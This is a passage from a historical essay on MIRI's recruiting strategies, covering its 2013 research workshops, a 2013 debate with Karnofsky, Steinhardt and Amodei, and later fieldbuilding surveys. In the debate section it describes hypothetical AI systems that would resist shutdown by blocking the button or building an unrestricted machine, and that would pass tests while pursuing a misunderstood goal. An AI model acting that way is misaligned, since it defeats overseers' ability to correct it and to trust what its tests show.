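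Christiano arrived with the idea of using probabilities where proof was impossible. Alfred Tarski had shown that a consistent formal language of the usual kind cannot define truth for its own sentences, but Christiano hoped that such a language might still describe its own probabilities. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Neither 29% nor 30% seems a stable answer, because the sentence is true if you assign it 29% and false if you assign it 30%.

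Christiano's solution was to make you very slightly unsure of your own probability. You assign the sentence almost exactly 30%. You also think there is a 30% chance that the exact figure is a tiny bit below 30%, and a 70% chance that it is a tiny bit above. The sentence is true only if the figure is below 30%, so 30% is the right probability for it. In general, for any sentence φ, the system satisfies

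if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P(φ) < *b*) = 1

This means that it can be certain its probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, for example, without knowing the exact number.

The four spent the week proving that one version of the idea after another would not work. A day after the workshop was supposed to end, they found one that did. They had shown that suitable probabilities exist, but not how to compute them or how a self-modifying AI would use them. Readers were still impressed. One had never expected MIRI to produce anything scientifically noteworthy. Another thought that good results would attract more talented mathematicians, who would produce more, which was close to MIRI's own theory of impact. A third found the mathematics interesting but could not see that it was relevant to AI safety.

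MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) lists only Yudkowsky as working for MIRI. MIRI had got its first mathematical result largely from people it did not employ.

### Who came, and whom MIRI hired

MIRI ran five more workshops in 2013. Each opened with a day or two of tutorials on the open problems, which the participants then tried to solve. MIRI's *2013 in Review* gives the workshops' sizes and results.

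| Workshop | Participants | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 12 | 3 weeks | As many open problems as possible |
| July | 8 | 1 week | Self-trust and uncertainty about logical facts |
| September | 11 | 1 week | Decision theory |
| November (Oxford) | 11 | 1 week | As in July |
| December | 13 | 1 week | As in July |

The April participants improved the probabilistic logic and made progress on a second approach to the Löbian obstacle. They also worked on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if they cooperated, and studied programs that can read each other's code and cooperate once they have proved that the other will too. The November and December workshops together led to seven technical reports. Muehlhauser judged that MIRI had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all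 its previous years. But he thought that, counting unpublished work, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress from 2000 to 2012 than MIRI and its workshops made in 2013.

Thirty-five researchers attended at least one workshop. Almost all were under 30, and only three were assistant professors or more senior. Fifteen had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science. Muehlhauser concluded that MIRI needed more experienced people, who would know more of the existing results and be better at writing up new ones.

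MIRI opened applications in June and received 227 serious ones by the end of the year. By then it had judged 60 of the applicants promising and still had 47 applications to process. Twenty-three of the 60 had attended a workshop, and about half of those 23 had previously had little or no contact with MIRI.

In March 2014 MIRI announced that it had hired two workshop participants, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares (MIRI, 2014). Fallenstein had attended four workshops and contributed several new results. MIRI had ended 2013 with four full-time administrative staff and one full-time researcher, Yudkowsky, so the two hires tripled its research staff.

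Soares was working at Google when he came to the December workshop. He had prepared by studying textbooks from MIRI's list of recommended courses, and MIRI believed he could not have attended without them. He says in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director, Nate Soares* that he wrote a dozen papers in his first year or so, half of them as the main author. He became executive director in 2015. MIRI had usually looked for mathematical ability rather than taught it, but in this case a capable person became useful within a year by studying from a free reading list. Only about a dozen people had contacted MIRI about the list by the end of 2013, although others were probably using it.

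The workshops were also cheap. MIRI expected each one to cost about $5,000, or $25,000 for five, which comes to $12,500 per hire. The true cost must be higher, because this estimate leaves out staff time and the April workshop lasted three weeks. But MIRI could see how people did on real problems before offering them a salary, a much better test than the conversations Yudkowsky had relied on in 2008. According to MIRI's *Research Workshops*, three other participants from 2013, Critch, Abram Demski and Patrick LaVictoire, later worked there too. That makes at least five of the 35 participants, or one in seven.

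Less Wrong deserves some credit for the research. A workshop in March 2010 had led to a mailing list on decision theory, where people outside MIRI, including Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev, did much of the subsequent work. They had developed many of their ideas on Less Wrong. A supporter who counted only full-time researchers in 2011 would have missed these contributors, who cost MIRI almost nothing. Dai and Slepnev both attended the September workshop.

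One of MIRI's reasons for choosing mathematics also became weaker during 2013. In April, MIRI had hoped that mathematical problems would interest people who did not care about AI. By the end of the year, Muehlhauser still thought such people could contribute, but he had found that people who saw the problems as Friendly AI research made much more useful progress. Others could work all day on something very close to what MIRI wanted without producing anything it could use. A well-stated problem could attract mathematicians, but MIRI still had to persuade them that AI mattered, much as Muehlhauser's 2012 criteria had implied.

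### The October conversation

On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to discuss whether this was a good strategy. He brought two scientists from Stanford who shared some of his doubts. Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. MIRI (2014) published a summary that all five had approved, along with a 62-page transcript edited for clarity and privacy.

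According to MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky began by saying that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI planned to assemble people who could and find the money to pay them. It would hold workshops and "factor out community growth stuff to CFAR as much as possible". He wanted to gather people who would do the research, rather than people who would influence others.

Muehlhauser also favored the change because technical problems seemed to attract "higher-g thinkers" (people of higher general intelligence) more easily than strategy research did. He wanted the smartest people in the world to work on the technical problems and then think about strategy too. He was already inviting workshop participants to a reading group on the draft of *Superintelligence*, a book on AI risk by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. But MIRI ran no comparable workshops on strategy in 2013, so it could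 not directly compare the people each subject would attract.

Steinhardt thought this was too simple, because people have different skills and he was not sure that mathematicians had the best ones for this work. Karnofsky agreed that MIRI needed more people, but wanted it to spend more time with Steinhardt's colleagues and others who worked on AI, and less with whichever academics happened to pay attention. He thought Friendly AI was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained himself, and that it needed to become a field like string theory, with a large and varied community of brilliant academics.

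Yudkowsky doubted that academics would do the work well even if they took it up. He said that people who invented schemes for Friendly AI almost never asked how their schemes might fail, as a computer security expert would. Karnofsky replied that academics routinely criticise ideas once they take a subject seriously. He said they lacked "cause neutrality", the willingness to choose a problem because it matters rather than because it is in their field. MIRI would not need to teach them this if it could interest them for some other reason. Amodei added that Yudkowsky's examples all came from Friendly AI, whose importance was in dispute, and asked for one from another subject. Steinhardt advised judging newcomers by their general skills rather than their proposals for at least their first 100 hours.

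MIRI's experience gives some support to Karnofsky's argument. Yudkowsky said that Fallenstein had been working on the subject for many weeks and might well be developing the skills he had in mind. If so, good people could acquire them by doing the work, as Karnofsky expected.

Karnofsky said that the best hope was to solve the problem of cause neutrality and get people interested in Friendly AI. Yudkowsky answered, "That kind of is the whole CFAR strategy", and added that CFAR also aimed at other mental skills. At the time, CFAR's website still promised to help people with health, family and work. His remark supports Salamon's later statement that CFAR had mostly hoped to reach small groups. Yudkowsky did not speak for CFAR's staff, but he had helped to start the organization and had little reason to mislead his listeners about it.

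### Could MIRI hand the problems over?

The group also disagreed about how much work MIRI would have to do before outsiders could help. Amodei thought MIRI only had to describe a problem in plain English and explain why it mattered, because academics are trained to do the rest. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to solve 50% to 80% of a problem first.

As an example, they then discussed Yudkowsky's wish to design an AI that could rewrite itself but would have no reason to remove its own shutdown button. Steinhardt suggested running any program with an extra rule that it must stop when a certain input changes from zero to one. Yudkowsky objected that this only constrained the machine the AI was running on, and the AI could build another machine without the rule. He wanted an AI that would not put out a hand to block the button even while pursuing a goal, such as stacking red blocks as high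 as possible. After a long exchange, Steinhardt understood the problem but did not think it was the right one to work on yet.

This was a very small test, but it favours Yudkowsky. Steinhardt was able, interested and familiar with MIRI's ideas, and he still needed several attempts to grasp the problem. Most academics would have given up sooner. His eventual answer also shows that clear explanation was not enough, because researchers have their own views about which problems to tackle first.

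MIRI chose problems partly for how easily it could hand them to other people. Yudkowsky said that the Löbian obstacle might never arise in a real AI, and that he valued it because it was clear enough for others to start on. This is a sensible way to begin a new field, but recruiting with such problems selects people who are good at them, whether or not the problems turn out to be important.

### Why the right recruits depend on the kind of AI

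If people build AI on explicit reasoning whose important properties they can prove, the field needs logicians and mathematicians. Machine-learning researchers are better prepared for the work required if AI learns its behaviour from data, which is to determine what a trained system has learned and how it will behave in new situations.

MIRI's Muehlhauser said the fastest route to a general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". But he and Yudkowsky wanted mathematicians because they thought a *safe* AI would need a different design from the start. Yudkowsky was willing to include learned components, such as those for vision, and did not expect to prove theorems about the outside world. He wanted something close to proof for the part of the system that changes its own code, because a small chance of error at each change adds up over many changes.

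Yudkowsky distrusted statistical tests because an AI's situation would change as it became more powerful. An AI whose goal is to get smiles may make people happy while that is the only way to get them. It would pass every test during that time, but it would no longer need happy people once it could manufacture smiling faces directly. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible because they thought an AI capable enough to be dangerous would need a less brittle understanding of the world. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would understand the difference between happy people and manufactured smiles perfectly well, but its programmers would have misunderstood its goal.

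There are therefore two questions, what kind of AI people will build and whether they can make that kind safe. The answers lead to different recruits:

| What happens | Whom to recruit |
|---|---|
| The first powerful AI rests on explicit, provable reasoning | Mathematicians and logicians |
| It learns from data, and researchers can make such systems safe | Machine-learning researchers |
| It learns from data, and nobody can make such systems safe in time | Mathematicians to design an alternative, and people who can persuade developers to wait for it |

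The last row is closest to what Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser believed, which is a difficult position for an organisation that has just cut its outreach. Steinhardt pointed out that the less technical work people do on safety, the earlier they have to build it into an AI's design and the more developers they have to persuade. Yudkowsky had little hope of persuading a careless project at a late stage, and was counting on one that already took the danger seriously. Muehlhauser admitted it was quite reasonable to ask how a nonprofit could build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built an unfriendly one.

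Someone unsure about the forecast could still have defended recruiting mathematicians. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the problem calls for mathematicians and a 70% chance that it calls for machine-learning researchers, and that the wrong kind of recruit is a tenth as useful as the right kind. A mathematician is then worth 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37 of an ideal recruit, and a machine-learning researcher 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73. If mathematicians are more than twice as easy to recruit, they are still the better choice. MIRI had clear problems to offer mathematicians and few to offer anyone else.

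Steinhardt told Muehlhauser how to change that in another conversation, which MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase. He would start from the fact that people increasingly rely on autonomous systems, and ask how to prevent unacceptable errors in them. Researchers would not have to accept MIRI's unusual views about self-improving AI. He recommended work on turning what people want from a program into exact requirements, which specialists knew to be important and very hard. Muehlhauser had drafted something similar, but some people feared that it would lead researchers to work of little value, and he doubted that it would interest them in the problems Yudkowsky considered useful.

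Steinhardt also thought that Yudkowsky's writing had drawn many people to Less Wrong but did not suit the researchers MIRI now wanted. He thought that capable sceptics do not necessarily want something exciting that argues for a particular view, and that Muehlhauser's plainer style would probably work better on academics. Steinhardt was one graduate student, but he was the kind of person MIRI hoped to attract. His opinion suggests that the funnel was less efficient than its supporters assumed, because essays that kept a large audience reading could put off some of the few people it was meant to find.

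### How the forecast fared

In October, Yudkowsky said of neural networks, "They're still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt replied that they were the hottest thing around. Yudkowsky distinguished the newer networks from the older ones, whose admirers had seemed to him to enjoy not understanding them. Steinhardt was right about the direction of the field. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data. Muehlhauser's guess about the fastest route was much closer to what happened than Yudkowsky's remark, though he had drawn no conclusion from it about whom to recruit.

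MIRI was slow to change its recruiting. A reader of its later research guide noticed that machine learning had disappeared from the recommended subjects, and learned that this was mostly because the new guide had a different purpose. When Soares took over MIRI in 2015, he promised in *I am Nate Soares, AMA* to engage more with mainstream academics. In August 2016 MIRI began a series of workshops for people with a background in machine learning, on questions such as how to judge an explanation of an AI's plan. By 2017 Christiano, whose idea had started the mathematical workshops, was working at OpenAI, which builds machine learning systems.

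The success of neural networks shows what kind of AI people would build but not whether they can make it safe, so Yudkowsky's argument for a different design could still be correct. But a different design helps only if somebody builds it first or the other developers wait. MIRI (2024) expected to prioritize policy and communications over research, reversing its 2013 decision to put outreach aside.

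## What the two strategies assumed, and how the assumptions held up

Before MIRI returned to outreach in 2024, the same small group had tried six ways of finding or producing the people it needed. The table compares these methods, but their costs are not strictly comparable because one is a whole organisation's budget and another is the price of a single workshop.

| Effort | Stated aim | Actual audience | Cost | Intended path to lower AI risk | Known result |
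|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for programmers, 2000–08 | Assemble a small, brilliant team | People on mailing lists and readers of a wiki page | Mainly a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky | The team builds a Friendly AI before anyone builds a dangerous one | One main colleague by January 2010 |
| Rationality essays and Less Wrong, 2006–09 | Create better reasoners for many causes | Perhaps 25,000 readers a month | 21 months of Yudkowsky's daily writing | Some of the reasoners support work on AI | A large community, some donors and unpaid researchers |
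| The institute's programmes, 2009–11 | Recruit, train and spread the message | Visiting Fellows, campers and about 1,000 people at each Summit | About $500,000 a year for the whole institute | Supporters pay for a research team and a few join it | A new director, some donations and little-cited papers |
| Plan for gifted students, 2012 | Find young mathematicians | A few dozen teenagers a year at SPARC, and readers of HPMOR | About $30,000 for SPARC's first session | The best students join a Friendly AI team | Able, enthusiastic students, but few known researchers by 2018 |
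| CFAR workshops, 2012–20 | Better reasoning for everyone, then AI safety from 2016 | About 1,900 guests | $3,900 a guest at full price, plus donations | Guests think better, and some work on AI or fund it | A useful network, with an unclear effect on reasoning |
| MIRI's workshops, 2013 | Solve open problems and find people to work on them | 35 researchers | About $5,000 a workshop, plus staff time | Mathematics makes a safe design possible | At least five participants later worked at MIRI |

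Small programmes do well in a table like this partly because their results are easy to count. MIRI knew all 35 people at its workshops and could see which of them it hired, but nobody knows how many of Less Wrong's readers gave money or changed career because of what they read there. No row includes the last step, using a finished theory of Friendliness to build a powerful AI, because nobody has done it.

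### Comparing the channels

The funnel formula makes no distinction between a reader who could not do the research and one who could but prefers to do something else. Separating the two shows more clearly where the strategies differ:

researchers gained = people reached × share able to do the work × share of those who take it up

Dividing the number of researchers a channel gains by its cost gives researchers per dollar. In an invented example, a blog reaches 100,000 readers. One in 5,000 of them could do the work, and 5% of those 20 people take it up, so the blog gains one researcher. A summer school has 50 selected students. Half of them could do the work, and 4% of those 25 take it up, so the school also gains one researcher.

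If the school costs $3,000 a student, its researcher costs $150,000. If the blog takes 21 months of its author's time, as the Sequences did, and he earns Yudkowsky's 2011 salary of $80,000 a year, its researcher costs $140,000. The costs are so close that a small change in any of the other numbers would decide the matter:

| Change to the example | Researchers from the blog | Researchers from the school |
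|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| The work is easier, so one reader in 500 and every student could do it | 10 | 2 |
| The blog puts off able readers, so only one in 50,000 could do it | 0.1 | 1 |
| The blog reaches a million similar readers | 10 | 1 |
| The school persuades 20% of its able students | 1 | 5 |

Once half of a selective programme's students are good enough, even perfect selection would only double its yield, so its organisers should focus on persuading the students they already have. A blog can increase its share of able readers much more, which is why Muehlhauser's hope that HPMOR appealed especially to mathematicians mattered so much. The second row also shows that anyone who thinks Friendly AI research needs only moderate ability should usually prefer the large audience.

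The formula overstates a channel's yield when some of its recruits would have entered the field anyway. If half would have, the true gain is half as large. The formula also counts some people twice. A student who reads a blog at 14, attends a summer school at 17 and becomes a researcher at 22 is counted under both the blog and the school. If the school succeeds mainly with students who already know the blog, closing the blog to save money would also make the school less effective.

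The broad strategy also brings in donors, staff and public support. If one in 2,000 of the hypothetical blog's readers gives $500 a year, the blog raises $25,000 annually and recovers its cost in six years, even if it produces no researchers. Some readers become staff, as Muehlhauser did. Public support is harder to value, because a thousand more sympathisers may decide a vote in one country and have no effect in another.

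*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives some of the few real figures for the formula. BlueDot's courses have reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. That is about one in seven, or 14,000 times the invented blog's rate of one in 100,000. But people who sign up for a course on AI safety are already interested in it, and many would have entered the field without BlueDot.

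80,000 Hours allows for this by assuming that the courses made each of the 1,000 only about 10% more likely to join. Even then, an organisation with seven staff would have added nearly 100 careers to the field. The 10% is a guess, and at 1% the figure would be ten. The guide also puts the number of people working full-time on the risk at "over a thousand" in 2025. Either BlueDot has taught a very large part of the field, or the two counts are based on different definitions of a job in AI safety.

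### Whether reasoning can be taught

People can learn to avoid particular mistakes. Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, had volunteers play a computer game or watch a video about biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. A single session with the game immediately reduced the biases by at least 32%, and the reduction was still at least 24% two months or more later. The video had a smaller effect that lasted about as well.

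Those volunteers knew they were in a study of judgement. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge avoided this problem in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019) by training 290 graduate students either before or after they worked on a business case, without telling them that the two were connected. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Students trained beforehand were less likely to look only for evidence that confirmed their first idea, and less likely to choose the disastrous launch.

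Training helps with forecasting too. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang and colleagues report on four years of tournaments in which people forecast world events. Less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. A forecaster who would have scored 0.20 without it would score between 0.18 and 0.19, a small gain for very little training. CFAR's own follow-ups could not provide this kind of evidence, because the tournaments assigned people to the training at random and scored them on events that their confidence could not affect.

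The broad strategy needs more than this, because students have to use their skills on subjects their teacher never mentioned. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) tested whether graduate students could do this, using problems about everyday life. Two years of graduate work in psychology or medicine made students considerably better at applying statistical ideas to these problems. Graduate work in chemistry had no effect on any of the kinds of reasoning they tested. Yudkowsky claimed in 2009 that a person can become an excellent scientist without learning the general rules of evidence, and gave a laureate who was a chemist as an example. The result for chemistry students supports his claim.

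Training in reasoning carries over to new problems, at least when the training deals with messy evidence about people and the new problem resembles the old ones. It is less clear whether it carries over to AI risk. The successful experiments used problems that had right answers or outcomes that arrived within months, and a person trying to judge whether a future AI will be dangerous gets no such feedback.

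Less Wrong's own surveys cannot settle it either. According to *2011 Survey Results* (2011), 1,090 people answered that year's questionnaire, which asked when Newton published his *Principia* and how sure they were of their answer. On average they gave themselves a 34% chance of being right, and 42% of them were. They seemed much better calibrated than the general public, though the public's figures came from a different set of questions. But more than a quarter of those who were 100% certain were wrong. Even the good results may have little to do with the Sequences. The readers reported an average IQ of 140, and people who choose to read a blog about probability are likely to have been good at probability already.

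Fourteen years later, in the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), the organiser was still "madly, ravenously curious what works and what doesn't for raising the sanity waterline". Research on debiasing partly answers that question. Brief, specific training works better than sceptics such as Alexander might have expected, but nobody has shown that it works well enough to change what people do with their lives.

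### How much depends on a few researchers

The targeted strategy assumes that a few people do most of the valuable research. Publication counts have supported a moderate version of this for a century. In *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (1926), Alfred Lotka found that the number of authors with *n* papers is roughly proportional to 1/*n*². For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two, four with five and one with ten. If this holds exactly and nobody writes more than 100 papers, the 6% of authors with at least ten write about 45% of all papers.

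This is very unequal, but the other 94% of authors still write more than half of the papers. Papers also differ enormously in importance, which the count doesn't measure. The count doesn't show that the leading authors owe their position to ability alone, because early success brings money, assistants and better students, all of which lead to more papers.

*Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, estimated how much other scientists depend on the stars by studying the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. After a star's death, the co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The stars had evidently been helping them, but the co-authors kept up most of their output without that help.

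If ordinary researchers achieve little without a genius to direct them, as the 2008 argument about geniuses and assistants held, their output should collapse when the genius dies. Their output did not collapse, which suggests that their contributions mostly add to those of the stars. However, the co-authors were established scientists, much more capable than the "passable programmers" in that argument. Biology may also be easier to divide into separate projects than AI design, which Yudkowsky thought would need deep understanding from everyone on the team.

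Science as a whole has moved towards larger groups. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) examined nearly 20 million papers and found that teams increasingly outnumber solitary authors and write more of the most highly cited work. This counts against planning for nine people in a basement when the alternative is the kind of field Karnofsky recommended in 2013, with hundreds of researchers who can correct one another. It doesn't refute the targeted strategy, because a team can still depend on one exceptional member.

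### Finding them early

A test taken in childhood can identify extraordinary ability. *When Lightning Strikes Twice* (Makel et al., 2016) followed 259 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for their age before they turned 13. By age 40, 37% had doctorates, against about 2% of American adults. But only 7.5% had tenure at any university, including 4.3% at a research university.

These figures are impressive but discouraging for a recruiter. Nearly everyone in the group had the intelligence that Muehlhauser wanted, yet most of them did not become academics in any subject, let alone in one that hardly anyone had heard of. Some of the others no doubt did research in companies. Like an olympiad medal, a high score on the test is good evidence that someone could do the work but much weaker evidence that they will.

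Recruiters also make mistakes with adults who have already applied. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations in the field have published about hiring, reports that many AI safety research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that even the best ways of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with later job performance.

Because of such errors, a programme can succeed and still turn away most of the best candidates. If assessments and later performance are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, a programme that takes the top 3% of applicants will admit only about one in five of those who would have performed in the top 3%, though the people it admits will be well above average. The institute chose people in 2008 by talking to them, and it is unlikely to have done better.

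Whether recruiters start with teenagers matters less. In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed just over 200 people, most of whom were doing or considering work on the long-term future. The median respondent had first come across effective altruism or related ideas at 20, and 27% had done so by 18. On average, respondents thought 16 would have been the best age for them. But the survey went only to people who had stayed interested, so it left out anyone who heard about AI risk at 16, found it silly and never came back.

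### Whether better reasoners come to care about AI

Yudkowsky's 2009 argument didn't include an estimate of how many new rationalists would take an interest in AI, but the 2011 survey gives a rough idea. In it, 16.5% of readers chose unfriendly AI as the catastrophe they feared most, although 38.5% of respondents said they had read at least three quarters of the Sequences. Pandemics were the most common choice at 26%, and most of the people who chose them were thinking of an engineered disease.

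A reader could put pandemics first and still support research on AI, so the 16.5% probably understates the interest. But the respondents used a site Yudkowsky had founded, and a group that learned the same skills from someone else would presumably include fewer people worried about AI. Only 43 respondents worked in AI. If they were as likely as the others to consider it the greatest danger, about seven of them did.

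To compare casual and committed readers, one commenter combined how much of the Sequences people had read, how long they had been in the community, and their score on the site, then compared this measure with their answers. Committed readers were more likely to name unfriendly AI as the greatest risk. Yudkowsky would have predicted this result if the essays had taught them to reason.

But the committed readers were also more likely to accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, which the Sequences defend, and to have signed up to have their bodies frozen after death. They were less likely to prefer monogamy. Good reasoning might lead people to these views and choices, but so might spending years among others who share them. Readers who found the views strange may also have left. The survey took place at one moment, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

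Research on climate change suggests that skill in reasoning does not always bring agreement. Kahan and colleagues (2012) surveyed about 1,500 American adults for *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks*. The people who knew the most science and were best with numbers were the most divided over climate risks rather than the most worried, because those on each side were better at defending their own group's beliefs. If AI becomes a partisan subject, a general course in reasoning might produce more skilful opponents of AI safety as well as more skilful supporters.

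The broad strategy's weakest assumption was that teaching people to reason better would help them see the case for worrying about AI. It might well do so, but the available evidence gives no way to separate the effect of better reasoning from the influence of the people who taught it.

### What people in the field say influenced them

Other evidence comes from surveys of people who did enter the field. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes a 2020 survey that Open Philanthropy sent mainly to people whom its staff and advisers expected to do a great deal of good. Respondents described in their own words what had helped them most, and also rated a list of 34 organisations, authors and meeting places. Each item gained 1, 3 or 10 points if it had helped slightly, helped or helped a lot, and lost the same number if it had hindered them to the same degree.

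Yudkowsky's writing was among the strongest influences by several measures, along with the work of Bostrom and of the philosopher Peter Singer, 80,000 Hours, and local and university groups. CFAR and Less Wrong were in a second tier because they did very well on some measures and less well on others. Judging by these answers, a few authors had as much influence as whole organisations. The essays' influence is remarkable given that they took less than two years of one man's time at the institute.

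Open Philanthropy classified ten of the 34 items as rationalist and found that these tended to get a larger share of negative reactions than the rest, although some had few critics. It did not report this share for the essays or CFAR. People who had been completely put off were unlikely to be in the sample. Steinhardt's 2013 warning that Yudkowsky's style might put off the researchers MIRI wanted could therefore be right, even though many of those who stayed gave the essays credit.

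No single channel dominated. The best item on the list scored about 40 times as many points as the worst, but none got as much as 10% of the total. Rose had thought it plausible that a few efforts would have more than 100 times as much impact as the rest. When respondents named their few largest influences, individuals they had talked to, such as a friend or a mentor, got about 30% of the credit given to people, organisations, writings and groups. Writings got about half as much. Conversations seem to be at least as useful as essays in persuading people to do something about the dangers of AI.

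These answers are less reliable than the percentages make them look. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when respondents chose from its list, but 13th or 15th when they answered in their own words. About a fifth of the 50 respondents whom the researchers examined closely contradicted themselves, naming one organisation or author as a main influence in the first part of the questionnaire and preferring a different one in the second. Open Philanthropy acknowledges that leaders of several organisations on the list, including MIRI and CFAR, had advised on the questionnaire. Most of the influence recorded dates from 2015 to 2018, so the answers do not directly test what the institute did before 2013.

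The assessment also depends on what counts as doing good. Open Philanthropy gave more weight to respondents whose careers it considered more valuable. OpenAI did much better with these weights than without them, because its employees received high weights and thought highly of their employer. A critic who believes that OpenAI has made the world more dangerous would consider some of those careers harmful. 80,000 Hours mentions the view that the whole field has done more harm than good so far, for example by drawing attention to how profitable AI could be. Someone who holds that view would think outreach did more harm the more researchers it recruited.

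Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. Asya's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* gives results from a second survey in 2023, in which 329 people listed their four main influences without prompting. University groups appeared on the most lists, 82. Yudkowsky's writing appeared on 37 (11%), Less Wrong on 12, and ESPR, the summer school that grew out of SPARC's European pilot, on 7.

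These numbers resemble those of the invented blog and school. Yudkowsky's writing influenced five times as many people on the list as ESPR did, but it had vastly more readers than ESPR had students, so a far larger share of ESPR's students ended up on the list. If, say, 200,000 people had read him and 200 had attended ESPR, about one reader in 5,400 would be on the list, compared with one student in 29. Some of those students must already have been heading in that direction, since ESPR chose them for their promise and many had read Yudkowsky first.

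Two of the people Asya interviewed more or less followed the path that Muehlhauser had imagined in 2012, starting with HPMOR, but it took the later influence of other people to bring them into AI safety. Neel Nanda, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, found Less Wrong through HPMOR at 14 and went to ESPR at 17 or 18, but still expected to work in finance. He credits his later friends in effective altruism, a careers call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships with making AI safety seem like a real job. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, read HPMOR and Less Wrong at school, but did not expect advanced AI to arrive soon until he encountered the idea again through effective altruism around 2020.

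By 2011, 18% of respondents to the Less Wrong survey had found the site through HPMOR, while only one out of 1,090 had come from a class at school. This is little evidence of how well schools could teach reasoning, because hardly any were trying to teach it this way, but it does show that the waterline project had little connection to the education system it would have needed to reach the public.

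### How people enter the field now

Recruitment has become more organised and much better funded. Donors spent around $9 million on AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), while Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025. A talented programmer who wanted to help in 2004 had to live on almost nothing, but a similar programmer today can usually apply for a paid fellowship, spend a few months working with a mentor and then look for a job.

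*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, more than the "over a thousand" who were working full-time on AI safety a year earlier. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded organisations. MATS is one of the most prestigious programmes, so these rates may be lower elsewhere.

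The fellowships follow the targeted strategy on a much larger scale than the Singularity Institute ever did. They are highly selective, give people real research to do and do not try to improve the public's reasoning. But they seek hundreds of competent people in many specialities, mostly with machine learning experience, whereas the institute in 2012 wanted a handful of superhuman mathematicians. The field that has developed is closer to Karnofsky's large and varied field than to Yudkowsky's small team.

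The shortages have changed too. There are now plenty of able beginners but too few experienced researchers to supervise them. The same review reports that organisations have trouble finding managers, people who understand both policy and technology, and staff who can run programmes. 80,000 Hours describes a policy institute that received thousands of applications for its fellowship but heard from only a few qualified people when it tried to hire somebody to help run it. Salamon's 2009 advertisement for Visiting Fellows, which asked for managers and extraverts as well as mathematicians, seems to fit these shortages better than the earlier search for programmers.

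### Persuading the public instead of teaching it

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI adopted a third aim, to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everybody, and that governments should agree to stop anyone from building one. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller.

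The campaign's audience is as broad as the waterline project's supporters hoped for, but its purpose is different. The waterline project was meant to teach people a method and let them reach their own conclusions, while the campaign gives them a conclusion and the reasons for it. A reader could accept that conclusion without getting better at weighing evidence, and a very good reasoner could read the book and disagree. In Salamon's terms from 2016, this is signal-boosting rather than Brier-boosting. MIRI is at least open about it, which removes the confusion that troubled CFAR's supporters.

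One extra researcher can be useful even if nobody else joins, whereas public support for an international ban may achieve nothing until it is strong enough to move several governments, and then achieve a great deal at once. The formula for researchers gained therefore doesn't help in judging a campaign for a ban. A better test would be whether more politicians take up the proposal, and whether they come from more than one party. 80,000 Hours notes the fear that AI safety has become associated with liberal politics in America, which would make agreement harder.

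Yudkowsky once thought that each person needed at least a month of preparatory reading, but he and Soares now hope that a general reader can understand the argument from one short book, and their campaign depends on this. They may be right, because the reader has probably used a capable AI and no longer has to imagine one before thinking about its dangers. If so, progress in AI has given far more people some of the preparation that the Sequences were meant to provide.

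### If mathematical talent is no longer scarce

Progress in AI also threatens the premise of recruiting exceptional talent. Muehlhauser's first criterion in 2012 was high mathematical ability, and the search for olympiad medallists followed from the belief that very few people had enough of it. By late 2026, AI systems have proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and anyone can pay to use AI with a great deal of mathematical ability.

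In the formula, help from AI should greatly increase the share of people able to do the work. A researcher with good ideas and an ordinary mathematics degree can ask an AI to prove a lemma that would once have stopped him. An AI might now get through a week of failed attempts, like those at MIRI's November 2012 workshop, in an afternoon. A lower bar helps a large audience more than a selected one, as the second row of the earlier table shows.

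But the AI needs a well-stated problem, so it helps more with what MIRI called mathematics in 2013 than with what it called philosophy. Someone still has to decide what it would mean for an AI to accept correction, and someone has to notice when a valid proof is irrelevant to any system that people will build. Although Amodei, Steinhardt and Yudkowsky all had ample mathematical ability, they could not agree on such questions in 2013.

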